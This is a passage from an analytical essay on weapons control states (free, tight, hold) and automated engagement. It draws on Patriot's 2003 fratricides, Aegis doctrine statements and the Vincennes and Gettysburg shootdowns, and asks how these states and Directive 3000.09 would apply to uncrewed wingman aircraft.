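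Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same period. Two shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 sorties, which would be a very low error rate for most purposes. It produced a dreadful share of wrong engagements because there were so few right ones to make. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, and Patriot had engaged them all and still hit two friendly aircraft, the share would have been about 0.2%. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1 and concluded that the system's operating philosophy, which suited a heavy missile attack, was a poor match for this war. (It also judged the missile defense itself a substantial success, with eight of the nine intercepts confirmed and the ninth probable.)

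The Board also found that Mode 4 identification had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and its members were "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Air defense systems shared sensor data poorly too, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of Patriot itself.

The British board also found several causes. Besides the classification criteria and the missing codes, it listed the rules of engagement, which were not robust enough to stop a crew from engaging a misclassified friendly aircraft in self-defense. It also criticized the return route, because its planners had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

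Hawley looks further back, to Patriot's development and crew training. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but the developers did not fully correct this, and training did not warn crews about it. Crews practiced drills until they could do them by rote, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key seats. Hawley is reluctant to put much of the blame on operators who had done what the Army taught them.

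*Machine Failing* doubts that even experienced crews, given more control, could have done much with so little time and such poor identification data. The battery south of Karbala is a partial counterexample. Its officers did overrule the display, though they had a little more time and a reason to be suspicious.

### Would a stricter state have prevented the shots?

Neither weapons tight nor weapons hold would have saved the Tornado. Weapons tight bars fire on unknown tracks, but the computer had classified this one as an enemy missile. Weapons hold allows self-defense, and the crew believed the missile was heading for their own radar.

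A stricter control status could plausibly also change how people behave. A crew at weapons hold may check a target again before firing, and a commander worried enough to declare weapons hold may also put the launchers on standby. The board thought that waiting would probably have led to a reclassification, so even a short hesitation could have saved two lives. But a commander who wants delay can order it directly, and this crew's training discouraged hesitation.

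The F/A-18 case is similar. As far as anyone could tell, the track was a hostile ballistic missile, so weapons tight permitted the shot. The display also showed the missile heading for the battery's own position, which would have met the self-defense exception under weapons hold. If the command center ordered the launch, as Central Command reported in its summary, the exception for orders from higher authority might also have applied.

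The mode mattered more here. In semi-automatic mode, launchers brought to ready would not have fired until someone authorized the engagement. The crew might still have authorized it, because the track looked so convincing, but they would have had a last chance to check the target's speed.

In the F-16 incident, the F-16 fired the only shot, at a radar on the ground, and weapons control status does not cover air-to-ground fire. A stricter status restricts a battery's fire but does not stop its radar from tracking friendly aircraft.

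In both shootdowns, the computer had misidentified a friendly aircraft, or something near it, as a hostile missile before the weapons control status could make any difference. Only a rule stricter than weapons hold, with no exception for self-defense, would have prevented both shots. The Air Force imposed such a rule after the second shootdown.

### What changed afterwards

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew all their authority to engage, even in self-defense. A battery could then fire only when an Air Force controller specifically authorized it. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can request authorization. Iraq fired no more missiles that needed intercepting.

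Government Executive reported that the Army's lessons-learned center recommended operating air defense systems in manual rather than automatic mode and avoiding autonomous fire units. The Army later added more oversight to the chain of engagement decisions. It also added situations like those of 2003 to training and taught crews how to query the system's classifications. It tested a new coordination center at battalion level because it believed two people in a van could no longer handle engagements alone. The Royal Air Force began refitting its Tornado GR4s with new identification equipment, and its commander called for an identification check on every aircraft after takeoff.

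CNAS states that the Army has corrected the problems in Patriot and its training, but Hawley reported in 2007 that conditions like those behind the 2003 shootdowns were still "all-too-frequent" in a test of the upgraded software. In 2017 he wrote that such incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He also thought that training was still too short. Hawley is more convincing on this point because he took part in the testing and CNAS makes its claim in a footnote.

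According to Hawley, the Air Force still held engagement authority for every Patriot shot in January 2017. There is little public evidence about more recent practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Patriot among the fielded weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions, so the automatic capability remains, but it is harder to establish when US crews may use it. Eighteen countries now operate Patriot, presumably under their own rules.

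## Aegis: preset engagement rules and how crews stop them

Aegis is the combat system that connects radar and weapons on more than eighty US Navy warships. Like Patriot, it can fire without anyone approving the shot, but an Aegis crew writes its own conditions for this, often months before the ship meets an enemy. So when a commander changes the weapons control status, the crew may already have stored some of its decisions in a computer.

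*Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (Young, 1992) explains that once ships had radar-directed weapons against aircraft, people could no longer manually coordinate every step from detecting a target to firing at it. The Navy developed Aegis as antiship missiles became a more severe threat, and first deployed it in 1983.

An engagement has several steps. The radar detects a target, and a computer called Command and Decision merges the data from several sensors into one track. Operators select a weapon, and another computer works out when to fire and where the missile will meet the target, according to NAVSEA, the command that engineers the Navy's ships and their weapons. (That other computer is the Weapons Control System. It shares the abbreviation WCS with weapons control status but has nothing to do with it.)

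### How a doctrine statement works

Crews use "doctrine statements" to decide how much of this work the computers do. "Doctrine" here means a rule in the ship's computers, not a manual such as Joint Publication 3-01. The statements define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions, according to *Fire Control Systems*, an undated training text on Navy weapons.

The Navy does not publish the statements its ships use, and public descriptions of them are general. The conditions presumably include speed, altitude, range, bearing (the direction from the ship) and identity, since a track records all of these. An invented statement for a ship off a hostile coast might read:

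- If a track is labelled "unknown" or "hostile",
- and it has not given a friendly transponder reply,
- and it is flying faster than 450 knots and lower than 500 feet,
- and it is within 20 nautical miles, coming from the direction of the coast and heading for the ship,
- then engage it with missiles.

A target must meet every condition in the statement. The speed limit excludes helicopters, the altitude limit excludes airliners at cruising height, and the bearing excludes friendly jets returning from the open sea. So a friendly pilot whose transponder has failed still has some protection. But a missile that comes in at 600 feet, or from the seaward side, does not match the statement, and the crew must deal with it manually.

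The crew could also keep the same conditions and choose a milder action, such as an alert. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, another training text, describes a related Navy system for ships without Aegis. That system shows its operators a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires.

*Army of None* (Scharre, 2018), a book on autonomous weapons, gives the best public account of how crews prepare the statements. Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia, and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch. The officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis form a review board months before a deployment. They consider likely missions and the weapons of likely enemies, then recommend statements to the ship's captain, who approves them. A destroyer bound for the Persian Gulf may carry different statements from one bound for the western Pacific,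 because Iranian and Chinese missiles differ.

When the ship arrives, the crew switches the statements on with the weapons disabled, to see whether anything in the local traffic would trigger them. The ship's sensors can also perform differently in new waters. Filipoff's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* reports tests in which temperature, humidity and similar conditions changed the range at which an Aegis radar could track a target by a factor of three to four. If that range shrinks, a statement meant to engage at 20 miles may not trigger until the missile is much closer. After missile attacks on American ships in the Red Sea in 2016, the Navy updated its Aegis doctrine to account for effects it had not seen before in a live engagement.

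### Four settings, from manual to Auto-Special

Scharre describes four settings for engagements:

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the target | Carry out the engagement and fire |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution (the data needed to aim and launch) | Decide whether to fire, and fire |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Take a positive action before the missile launches |
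| Auto-Special | Engages any target that meets the conditions | Nothing, though a person can still stop the shot |

Auto-Special is the only setting in which Aegis can fire without a person acting. Auto SM, despite its name, still requires an operator to act. In the Defense Department's terms, Auto-Special makes the ship an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, while the other settings leave it semi-autonomous because an operator still selects the target. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) puts Aegis in the supervised group with Patriot and adds that crews can quickly return either system to human control.

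A captain can use different settings for different threats at the same time, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning. Crews also group statements into packages. One kind is for when people can examine each threat, and another is for "saturation", when more missiles are arriving than the crew can handle. Galluch told Scharre that once a crew has built and tested a package, it can activate it within seconds.

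At Dahlgren, sailors demonstrated the settings against simulated targets. A manual shot took well under a minute, and a Semi-Auto shot took less than half as long. In Auto-Special, Scharre counted "only a handful of heartbeats" between the sailors enabling the weapons and the launch.

Automation therefore saves perhaps half a minute a shot, which hardly matters against one missile but could matter against several. Suppose six missiles approach together at 500 knots, and a crew working manually handles them one at a time, taking 40 seconds for each. The crew would need four minutes, but the missiles would cover 20 nautical miles in less than two and a half. This example makes manual control look worse than it is, since a real crew could probably work on several missiles at once. Galluch's own reason for automation was that a watch team has only ten or twelve people, who may be controlling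 fighters, fighting small boats and launching a helicopter when the missiles appear, and can miss something.

The rest of the time, Galluch preferred to leave the statements off. He was comfortable sailing the Gulf for months with none active, as long as they were tested and ready.

### The firing key and the abort button

Even in Auto-Special, Aegis cannot fire unless someone has turned the key in the Fire Inhibit Switch, a hardware cutout between the computers and the weapons. When the key is out, or is in with a red light showing, no voltage can reach the weapons. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and makes the weapons live.

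In the demonstration, the tactical action officer, who directs the fighting from the ship's combat information center, turned the key to green just before each shot and back to red just after it. Once Auto-Special was on, the sailors kept a hand on the switch that could disable it, although Scharre had expected them to sit back.

An Aegis crew can also obey a "hold fire" order after launch by destroying the missile in flight. On the last run, Galluch let Aegis fire in Auto-Special and then ordered an abort. A sailor pushed a button, and the simulated missile destroyed itself a few seconds later.

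The key disables all the ship's weapons, so a captain who turns it to red to protect one friendly aircraft also stops new shots at any real missiles behind it. It also works only if somebody keeps it at red when it should be. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes an accident with a different missile system, during an exercise that part of the crew mistook for a real engagement. A sailor asked whether it was real, was told it was "real world" and did not check with the officers in charge. About a minute later, a technician was on the way to the launcher to set its inhibit switches to "arm".

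### What weapons control status does to the statements

The ship receives its weapons control status from outside, but the captain controls its doctrine statements. Published descriptions of Aegis mention no automatic link between the two, so the captain and crew presumably have to work out which statements each status allows. The analysis below relies only on the definitions.

Under weapons free, the invented statement above may be active as written, because it engages only "unknown" and "hostile" tracks. Under weapons tight, the crew would have to remove the word "unknown". Under weapons hold, the statement could stay active only if everything it matched would be a threat justifying self-defense. A fast, low object heading for the ship from a hostile coast might well qualify. If a similar statement protected a carrier ten miles away, the rules of engagement would have to settle whether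 defending the carrier counts as self-defense.

The active statements could fail to match the state in several ways. For example, a commander might change the state from free to tight while a statement that engages unknown tracks is still active. Until someone on the ship deactivates that statement or turns the key to red, Aegis could fire on an aircraft that the new state protects. A change from tight to free is less dangerous for friendly pilots, because if the crew leaves its statements unchanged, Aegis will still not engage unknown tracks.

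Aegis can also assign identities automatically, which can create a subtler conflict. For example, one rule might label any fast, low track without a transponder reply "hostile", and another might engage hostile tracks in Auto-Special. Together they would formally comply with weapons tight but permit fire on aircraft that nobody has examined, much as weapons free would.

A commander declares a weapons control status for a particular block of airspace, but a statement measures range and bearing from the ship, so a 20-mile engagement area moves with the ship. At 20 knots, the ship covers ten nautical miles in half an hour. A statement that was lawful when the captain activated it may by then cover part of a neighboring zone that is at weapons hold. Someone has to notice this, or the crew has to write the zone's boundary into the statement, if Aegis allows that.

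### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Crews in the Gulf were very alert to aircraft because a year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS *Stark*, with two missiles, killing 37 sailors.

The airliner and an F-14 fighter had taken off close together from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airlines and the Iranian military used. In Scharre's account, the crew somehow confused the two tracks. The F-14 turned away, while the airliner continued on its normal route, which led toward the *Vincennes*. The airliner's transponder was working and it was on a commercial airway, but the captain and crew became convinced that it was the fighter. They sent several warnings on military and civilian frequencies and got no answer. The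 captain then gave the order to fire.

Scharre doesn't say which setting Aegis was in. The captain's order is good evidence that it was not firing in Auto-Special, which needs no order, but the order is consistent with any of the other three settings. Whichever it was, people misidentified the aircraft and a person decided to shoot.

As in the Patriot shootdowns, weapons control status would not have helped much, because the crew believed that a hostile fighter was about to attack and every status permits self-defense.

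Scharre thinks more automation might have saved the airliner, because a well-written doctrine statement should have kept Aegis from firing on an aircraft with a working civilian transponder on a commercial route. CNAS similarly attributes the shot to the overloading of the ship's commanders and suggests that better automatic data processing might have prevented it.

This is plausible, but it depends on what the statement tests. If it tests the transponder reply, the route and the altitude, the airliner will not match, however frightened the crew is. If it tests only the identity label, and a sailor has wrongly entered "hostile", the computer will act on that mistake faster than the crew would. The invented statement above would not have matched the airliner once it had climbed past 500 feet. But the crew thought it was facing a fighter, and a statement written for fighters would have needed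 a much higher altitude limit. Even a perfect statement would not have prevented this shot, because the captain could still order a missile launch by hand.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets that were about to land on the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed the leading jet after both crew members had ejected, and the other narrowly missed the second jet. The Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation report a year later.

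The *Truman* and its escorts entered the Red Sea on 14 December, and the *Gettysburg* joined them on the 18th. The cruiser was in charge of air and missile defense for the whole group, but it had sailed with the others on only seven of the 45 days before the incident, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A different officer, on the *Truman*, controlled the defending fighters. In *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, considers this split one of the main causes. The cruiser's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing for that day's strike on Houthi forces in Yemen, and the slides left out the plan for the defending fighters and the joint engagement zones.

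The ship's means of identifying aircraft were failing too. Link 16, the data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft, had been down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m., Greenwich time. The watch log recorded an average of eleven failures a day in the friend-or-foe identification system over the previous week, and five more in the last five hours. The crew did not report these failures up the chain of command. The sailors on watch did not know the system was failing, according to TWZ, and a Navy officer later said the fault had affected other ships.

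The Houthis had responded to the strike with drones and cruise missiles, and the carrier had sent some of its returning jets back out to help with the defense. By the time the last of them returned, people on the *Gettysburg* believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

Shukla gives this sequence, in Greenwich time:

- At 11:23 p.m. the *Gettysburg* detected two incoming tracks. The captain, the tactical action officer and the officer who coordinated air defense considered them.
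- At 11:24 the ship announced by radio that it was engaging one of them, and fired in what the captain took to be self-defense. The jet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers.
- About 40 seconds later the ship fired at the other jet, which was five nautical miles behind and at 5,000 feet.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) puts both shots about a minute later, between 11:25 and 11:26. It also reports that the crew targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

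Accounts differ on how the crew had identified the jets. Air Force Times reports that the crew had tagged them "unknown" instead of "friendly". TWZ reports that the *Gettysburg* had identified the leading jet as a Houthi cruise missile, and The Washington Times (2025) also reports that the ship mistook it for an incoming missile. Both versions could be true if the screen label was "unknown" and the crew concluded that the jet was a missile.

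The difference would have decided whether weapons tight permitted the shot if the captain had not relied on self-defense. Accounts of the investigation do not give the weapons control status in force, and a stricter one probably would not have stopped him unless it had made him check again.

They do not name the Aegis setting either, but they consistently describe the shots as the captain's decision. The investigators concluded that the decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little training together, poor cohesion in the group and, on the cruiser, a lack of "forceful backup", meaning subordinates willing to challenge a mistaken captain.

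The invented doctrine statement would not have triggered an engagement, because the leading jet was 150 knots too slow and 1,500 feet too high to match it. But the Houthis were also sending drones, which are slower than cruise missiles and can fly higher. A looser statement that covered drones, and that relied on a missing transponder reply to tell friend from foe, could easily have matched a Super Hornet on its landing approach.

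There was a small chance to stop the second missile. The strike group's lawyer noticed at 11:25 that the supposed missile had friendly tracks on it, according to Air Force Times. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The *Gettysburg* fires under command by negation, a Navy practice in which a subordinate goes ahead unless a superior objects. The battle watch captain, the strike group's officer on duty, could have objected, but he gave no order to break off, cease fire or hold fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. An order would have had to get through within about 40 seconds of the first launch to prevent the second.

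It is unclear whether anyone tried to abort the second missile in flight. The jet's crew saw the missile's motor burn out while their pilot accelerated away. The missile then passed one or two plane lengths behind them and hit the water. Shukla credits the pilot's maneuver for the miss. A prompt abort from the ship should have destroyed the missile well before it got that close, so if the cruiser's crew did try to abort it, they probably did so late.

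The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and introduced fifteen training initiatives, according to TWZ.

### How Aegis differs from Patriot

In 2003 Patriot crews could choose among a few operating modes, but other people had written the rules for those modes years earlier. Scharre argues that Patriot's automation therefore carried out the intentions of its designers, while Aegis carries out those of the ship's captain. Much of the captain's judgment goes into the doctrine statements before the battle, when there is time to debate an altitude limit and test it.

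Aegis and Patriot also differ in who makes the decisions. On an Aegis ship, only the captain, or the tactical action officer with the captain's written delegation, may activate doctrine statements. Galluch had eighteen years' experience and had served on three Aegis ships before he took command of one. The Patriot officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training. Hawley told Scharre that Aegis crews also learn more from daily work because they use the system constantly at sea, while Army crews train in a "sham environment".

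Scharre wrote that nothing like the *Vincennes* disaster had happened in almost thirty years, and took this as evidence that a careful organization can run such a system safely. That argument is weaker now that the *Gettysburg*, with the same key, the same kind of statements and a captain in charge, has fired on two friendly jets within a minute.

A person decided to fire in both cases, so neither is evidence against the statements or evidence that Auto-Special is safe. Captains seldom switch it on, and crews that test their statements in a new region do so in peacetime traffic. The *Vincennes* encountered an airliner and a fighter from the same airport during a gun battle, and the *Gettysburg* encountered its own jets returning late after a missile attack. A captain who writes a statement months ahead has to anticipate situations like these.

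## Applying the three states to uncrewed wingmen

Only a human operator decides whether a collaborative combat aircraft fires a weapon, according to the Air Force's account of its July 2026 test. The Defense Department describes its use of autonomy in general similarly. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an official who said in June that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and cited Directive 3000.09 in support.

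The directive does not require human approval of every shot. The 2023 text calls for weapons that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sets out how senior officials can approve a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before that revision, made the same point about the earlier text. The directive therefore leaves room for the Air Force to ask for something looser.

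### How present practice differs from weapons hold

Present practice is closest to weapons hold, because a wingman that fires only when its operator tells it to is in effect waiting for an order from higher authority. But a wingman under attack has to wait for its operator, whereas the pilot of a crewed fighter at weapons hold can fire in self-defense without asking anyone.

A crewed fighter's "higher authority" is someone further up the chain of command, but a wingman's would be its operator, who may be a junior officer flying a single-seat jet a few miles away. The operator must also obey a weapons control status, so if the whole force is at weapons hold, the operator cannot get around it by telling the wingman to shoot.

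Because states can differ by weapon, the wingmen could be at weapons hold while the crewed fighters are at weapons tight. Suppose an F-22 pilot at weapons tight leads two wingmen at weapons hold, and a controller identifies an approaching jet as hostile. If the pilot has engagement authority, she may fire at the jet immediately, but neither wingman may fire until she orders it to, even if it has a better shot. Weapons tight allows her to give that order because the jet has been identified as hostile, and the order meets the wingman's requirement under weapons hold.

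This arrangement is cautious and needs no new controls, but one busy person has to authorize every shot. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a collaborative combat aircraft, describes a pilot flying at maximum speed to intercept an enemy fighter who can spare the wingman only one command every five minutes. Two jets approaching each other at a combined 1,000 knots cover more than 80 nautical miles in that time, so the fight might be over before the second command.

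Hurried approval may not help much either. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an essay by Michael Carey of the American Society for AI, argues that an operator who approves machine-generated targets in seconds is not exercising judgment, and is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". The Tornado shootdown supports this, since a person probably chose to fire and believed the computer. But the officers south of Karbala looked at the flight data and held their fire. Human approval stops some wrong shots, and probably stops more when the person has a second source of information and time to look at it.

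It is also unclear how much a single approval can cover, since the aircraft can run the firing sequence within "pilot-defined parameters". A pilot who sets parameters that describe one particular jet has ordered a shot, but a pilot who sets them to cover any enemy fighter inside a 40-mile box for the next 20 minutes has declared something very like weapons tight, even if the Air Force uses another term.

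### Two kinds of weapons tight

A state could apply to a wingman in two ways. It could limit what the pilot may order, in which case tight and free mean the same for the wingman's missiles as for the pilot's own. Or it could act as a standing permission for the wingman's mission autonomy software to fire without asking. The table below is based on the second reading and shows who would do what, as inferred from the definitions.

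| State | Who declares the target hostile? | Who decides to fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold, on an order | A person, or the aircraft if a person accepts its label | A person |
| Weapons hold, in self-defense (if the wingman has this exception) | The aircraft | The aircraft |
| Weapons tight, with a person identifying | A person | The aircraft |
| Weapons tight, with the aircraft identifying | The aircraft | The aircraft |
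| Weapons free | Nobody has to | The aircraft |

Weapons tight needs two rows because its definition does not specify who must identify the target as hostile. This matters less in a crewed fighter, where the pilot can still question the identification. When an uncrewed wingman has standing permission to fire, who identifies the target determines whether any person has considered that particular target before the aircraft fires.

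Suppose a wingman is on patrol and has three tracks within range:

- Track A is a jet that a controller has identified as hostile.
- Track B is a jet that the wingman's own sensors match to an enemy type. No person has looked at it.
- Track C is a jet that nobody has identified and that does not answer on its transponder.

At weapons hold, the wingman may not fire on any of the three without an order, unless one attacks and the wingman has a self-defense exception. At weapons tight, it may fire on A if a person makes the identification, or on A and B if the aircraft does. At weapons free, it may fire on all three.

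A pilot might hear "weapons tight" on the radio and assume it means A only, while the software accepts its own labels as sufficient. If the wingman then shot at B, it would be obeying the state, but the pilot would be surprised. The two arrangements need different names, or at least different indications on the pilot's display. Directive 3000.09 supports this, since it requires an interface that clearly indicates which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform.

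Even "a person identifies" may be untrue, because a wingman that receives a "hostile" label over a data link may be unable to determine whether a person or an automatic system made it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the military looks for autonomy in the wrong place, in the drone or the munition, when software elsewhere may combine the sensor data, choose the targets and direct the weapons. It says the definition of an autonomous weapon system should cover that software too. A smaller fix for weapons tight would be to have each label record whether a person had confirmed it, so that the wingman could ignore labels no person had confirmed.

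The choice of whose labels the wingman uses matters when their error rates differ. In the earlier invented example of 80 friendly and 20 hostile aircraft, the defenders wrongly label 1% of the friendly aircraft "hostile" and correctly label 70% of the hostile ones. If the wingman's software also recognizes 70% of the hostile aircraft but mislabels 3% of the friendly ones, the same declaration of weapons tight permits fire on 0.8 friendly aircraft when the wingman uses the defenders' labels and 2.4 when it uses its own.

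The commander could also require both labels to agree. If the errors were independent, that would cut the number of friendly aircraft at risk to 0.024, but the wingman could fire on only 9.8 of the hostile aircraft instead of 14. In reality the errors would not be independent, because a friendly jet with a dead transponder looks suspicious to everyone. The two Patriot batteries near Karbala, for example, made the same mistake.

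The 3% figure is made up, and the software might well do better than people. In the 2021 CNAS paper on autonomous functions, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, cites an analysis of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. The analysis found that misidentification caused about half of the casualties for which US forces were responsible, and that people made most of those mistakes. But US forces fought no air battles in Afghanistan, so this is weak evidence about telling one jet from another.

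### What Directive 3000.09 would require

Each arrangement is classified by who selects the target. The U.S. Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. In a semi-autonomous weapon, the software may find, track and identify potential targets and even choose when to fire, as long as an operator keeps control over target selection.

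Two cases are therefore easy to classify. If the wingman labels a jet hostile and the pilot picks that jet and orders the shot, the weapon is semi-autonomous, however heavily the pilot relied on the label. If the software labels the jet and fires without the pilot's approval, the weapon is autonomous.

Weapons tight with a person identifying targets is harder to classify as semi-autonomous or autonomous. A controller marks a track "hostile", and a wingman fires on it without further instruction. If the controller knew that wingmen would attack whatever he marked, he arguably selected the target, and the software only chose when to fire. If he marked it just to keep everyone's display accurate, the software selected the target. The classification could therefore depend on what the controller meant by the mark. The Air Force could remove the doubt by giving controllers a separate "attack this"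 mark, but they would then come close to ordering every shot.

| Arrangement | Likely class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Hold, on an order | Semi-autonomous | No, if the aircraft has no autonomous mode |
| Hold, in self-defense | Autonomous | No, if an operator supervises and the target is materiel |
| Tight, with a person identifying | Semi-autonomous if the person selected the target for engagement, otherwise autonomous | Only if autonomous |
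| Tight, with the aircraft identifying | Autonomous | Yes, outside the exempt uses |
| Free | Autonomous | Yes, outside the exempt uses |

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. A second approval is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

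A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes also needs the review, even if commanders intend to use only the semi-autonomous mode. So does a weapon that becomes autonomous later. This matters for wingmen because the mission autonomy software is separate from the aircraft. The Air Force could field a jet that fires only on command and later load software that can fire under weapons tight based on its own labels. The jet would then need the review, even though the airframe had not changed.

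A commander in the field could not loosen a wingman's weapons control status as freely as a crewed fighter's. Under the directive, combatant commanders must ensure that nobody uses these weapons outside the exempt categories without specific approval. If a general declared weapons free for a whole sector, the crewed fighters there could act on it at once, but a wingman approved only for shots on command would still have to wait for orders.

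### Which defensive uses are exempt

Some autonomous uses are exempt from the senior review, though they still need testing, a legal review and ordinary approval. Three of the exemptions could matter for a wingman.

One covers the defense of crewed platforms. An operator-supervised autonomous system may select and engage "materiel targets" in local defense against attacks that are time-critical or threaten to overwhelm the defenders. The defense may be "networked", so the weapon need not be on the platform it protects. A wingman that intercepts a missile headed for an F-22 seems to fit. A wingman that patrols for enemy fighters 60 miles ahead does not, because that is hardly local defense.

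A separate, looser exemption covers the defense of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, such as the wingman itself or another drone. It still requires an operator to supervise and the target to be materiel, but it does not mention local defense, time-critical attacks or saturation. If the exemption is read literally, the Air Force could get automatic defense of a drone past this step more easily than automatic defense of a pilot.

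The third covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force, again against materiel. Jamming an enemy radar would presumably qualify, so a wingman might be allowed to jam without approval long before it could shoot without it.

All three exemptions use the word "materiel," and its scope is unclear. A missile or an uncrewed drone plainly counts, but an enemy fighter may not, because it has a person in it. Patriot and Aegis can fire automatically at crewed aircraft, which suggests that the department could read the word broadly. Under a narrow reading, a wingman could use the exemptions to shoot down a missile but not the fighter that launched it.

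It is hard to find out how the department applies this in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions about the reviews. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still calls the department "largely unforthcoming" about specific weapons. If the current wingmen have no autonomous firing mode, they needed no senior review.

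### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the classification above follows the 2023 text.

The memorandum directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Both a faster review and a firm requirement that a pilot can always revoke a wingman's permission to fire would fit the memorandum.

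Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the Pentagon in June how the new version would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons. In his letter, he raised the possibility that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded system into shooting down an ally's aircraft, since the United States could then lose its bases or overflight rights in that country. The 1% and 3% error rates used above do not account for deliberate attempts to raise them.

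Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of updating the directive in 2022, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first, though he also wanted Congress to write the central role of human decisions into law.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had already approved a draft that would partly achieve this, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The draft would turn the directive's review process into law. It would also require that operators can supervise and stop autonomous systems, and that the systems record the data and logic behind each target selection. These records would show whether a wingman at weapons tight had acted on a person's label or its own. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

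### Proposals that come close

Several published works address parts of this problem, though the four below do not set free, tight and hold for collaborative combat aircraft.

Work's CNAS paper proposes seven principles for using weapons with autonomous functions. Under these principles, only a person may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill someone. The weapon may then complete the sequence on its own, within legal, spatial and time limits. Work considers this enough human judgment as long as the weapon's choice of target is tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack.

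Whether declaring weapons free for a wingman counts as such a decision seems to depend on whether there is a known target. If a commander knows a raid is coming and releases four wingmen against it, the declaration starts an attack, and the principles seem to allow it. A wingman on a standing patrol is different, because there may be nothing to attack when the commander declares the state. Work also requires the person who authorizes the weapon to know enough about the intended target and its surroundings, which is difficult when the target has not appeared yet.

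Work's own history of these weapons gives a reason for caution. The Pentagon developed and successfully tested LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack what it found. The Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas and longer searches. A wingman patrolling a box 50 nautical miles on each side would cover more than 50 times the area LOCAAS could search. A wingman does have a data link, which Work says could have solved the problem for LOCAAS but would have added cost and a new vulnerability.

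Carey's essay for the Lieber Institute describes a system in which a drone's permission to act autonomously depends partly on its location. Testers rate how well each system can perform a task. Commanders divide the battlefield into cells, classify each by risk, and cap the autonomy allowed there for a limited time. A highly rated drone might select its own targets in an empty cell but need a person's approval in one with a hospital. The drone carries the map and a clock from launch, so it can change its behavior at a boundary without a radio message. When the time runs out, it switches to its most restrictive mode.

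Air defenders will recognize much of this, since they already declare states for particular areas and times. Carey adds the system's rating and the automatic expiry, which would both be useful for wingmen. Under weapons tight, for example, a commander could let an aircraft identify targets itself only if its software had passed a test against friendly jets with failed transponders, and only for the next half hour.

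However, the map is less useful in the air than on the ground, where a hospital stays in its cell. An airliner at 450 knots crosses a 30-mile cell in four minutes. Commanders can close airspace to civilians, but they cannot rely on every pilot to know about the closure. Carey accepts that "the real work" is keeping the designations right as the battle moves.

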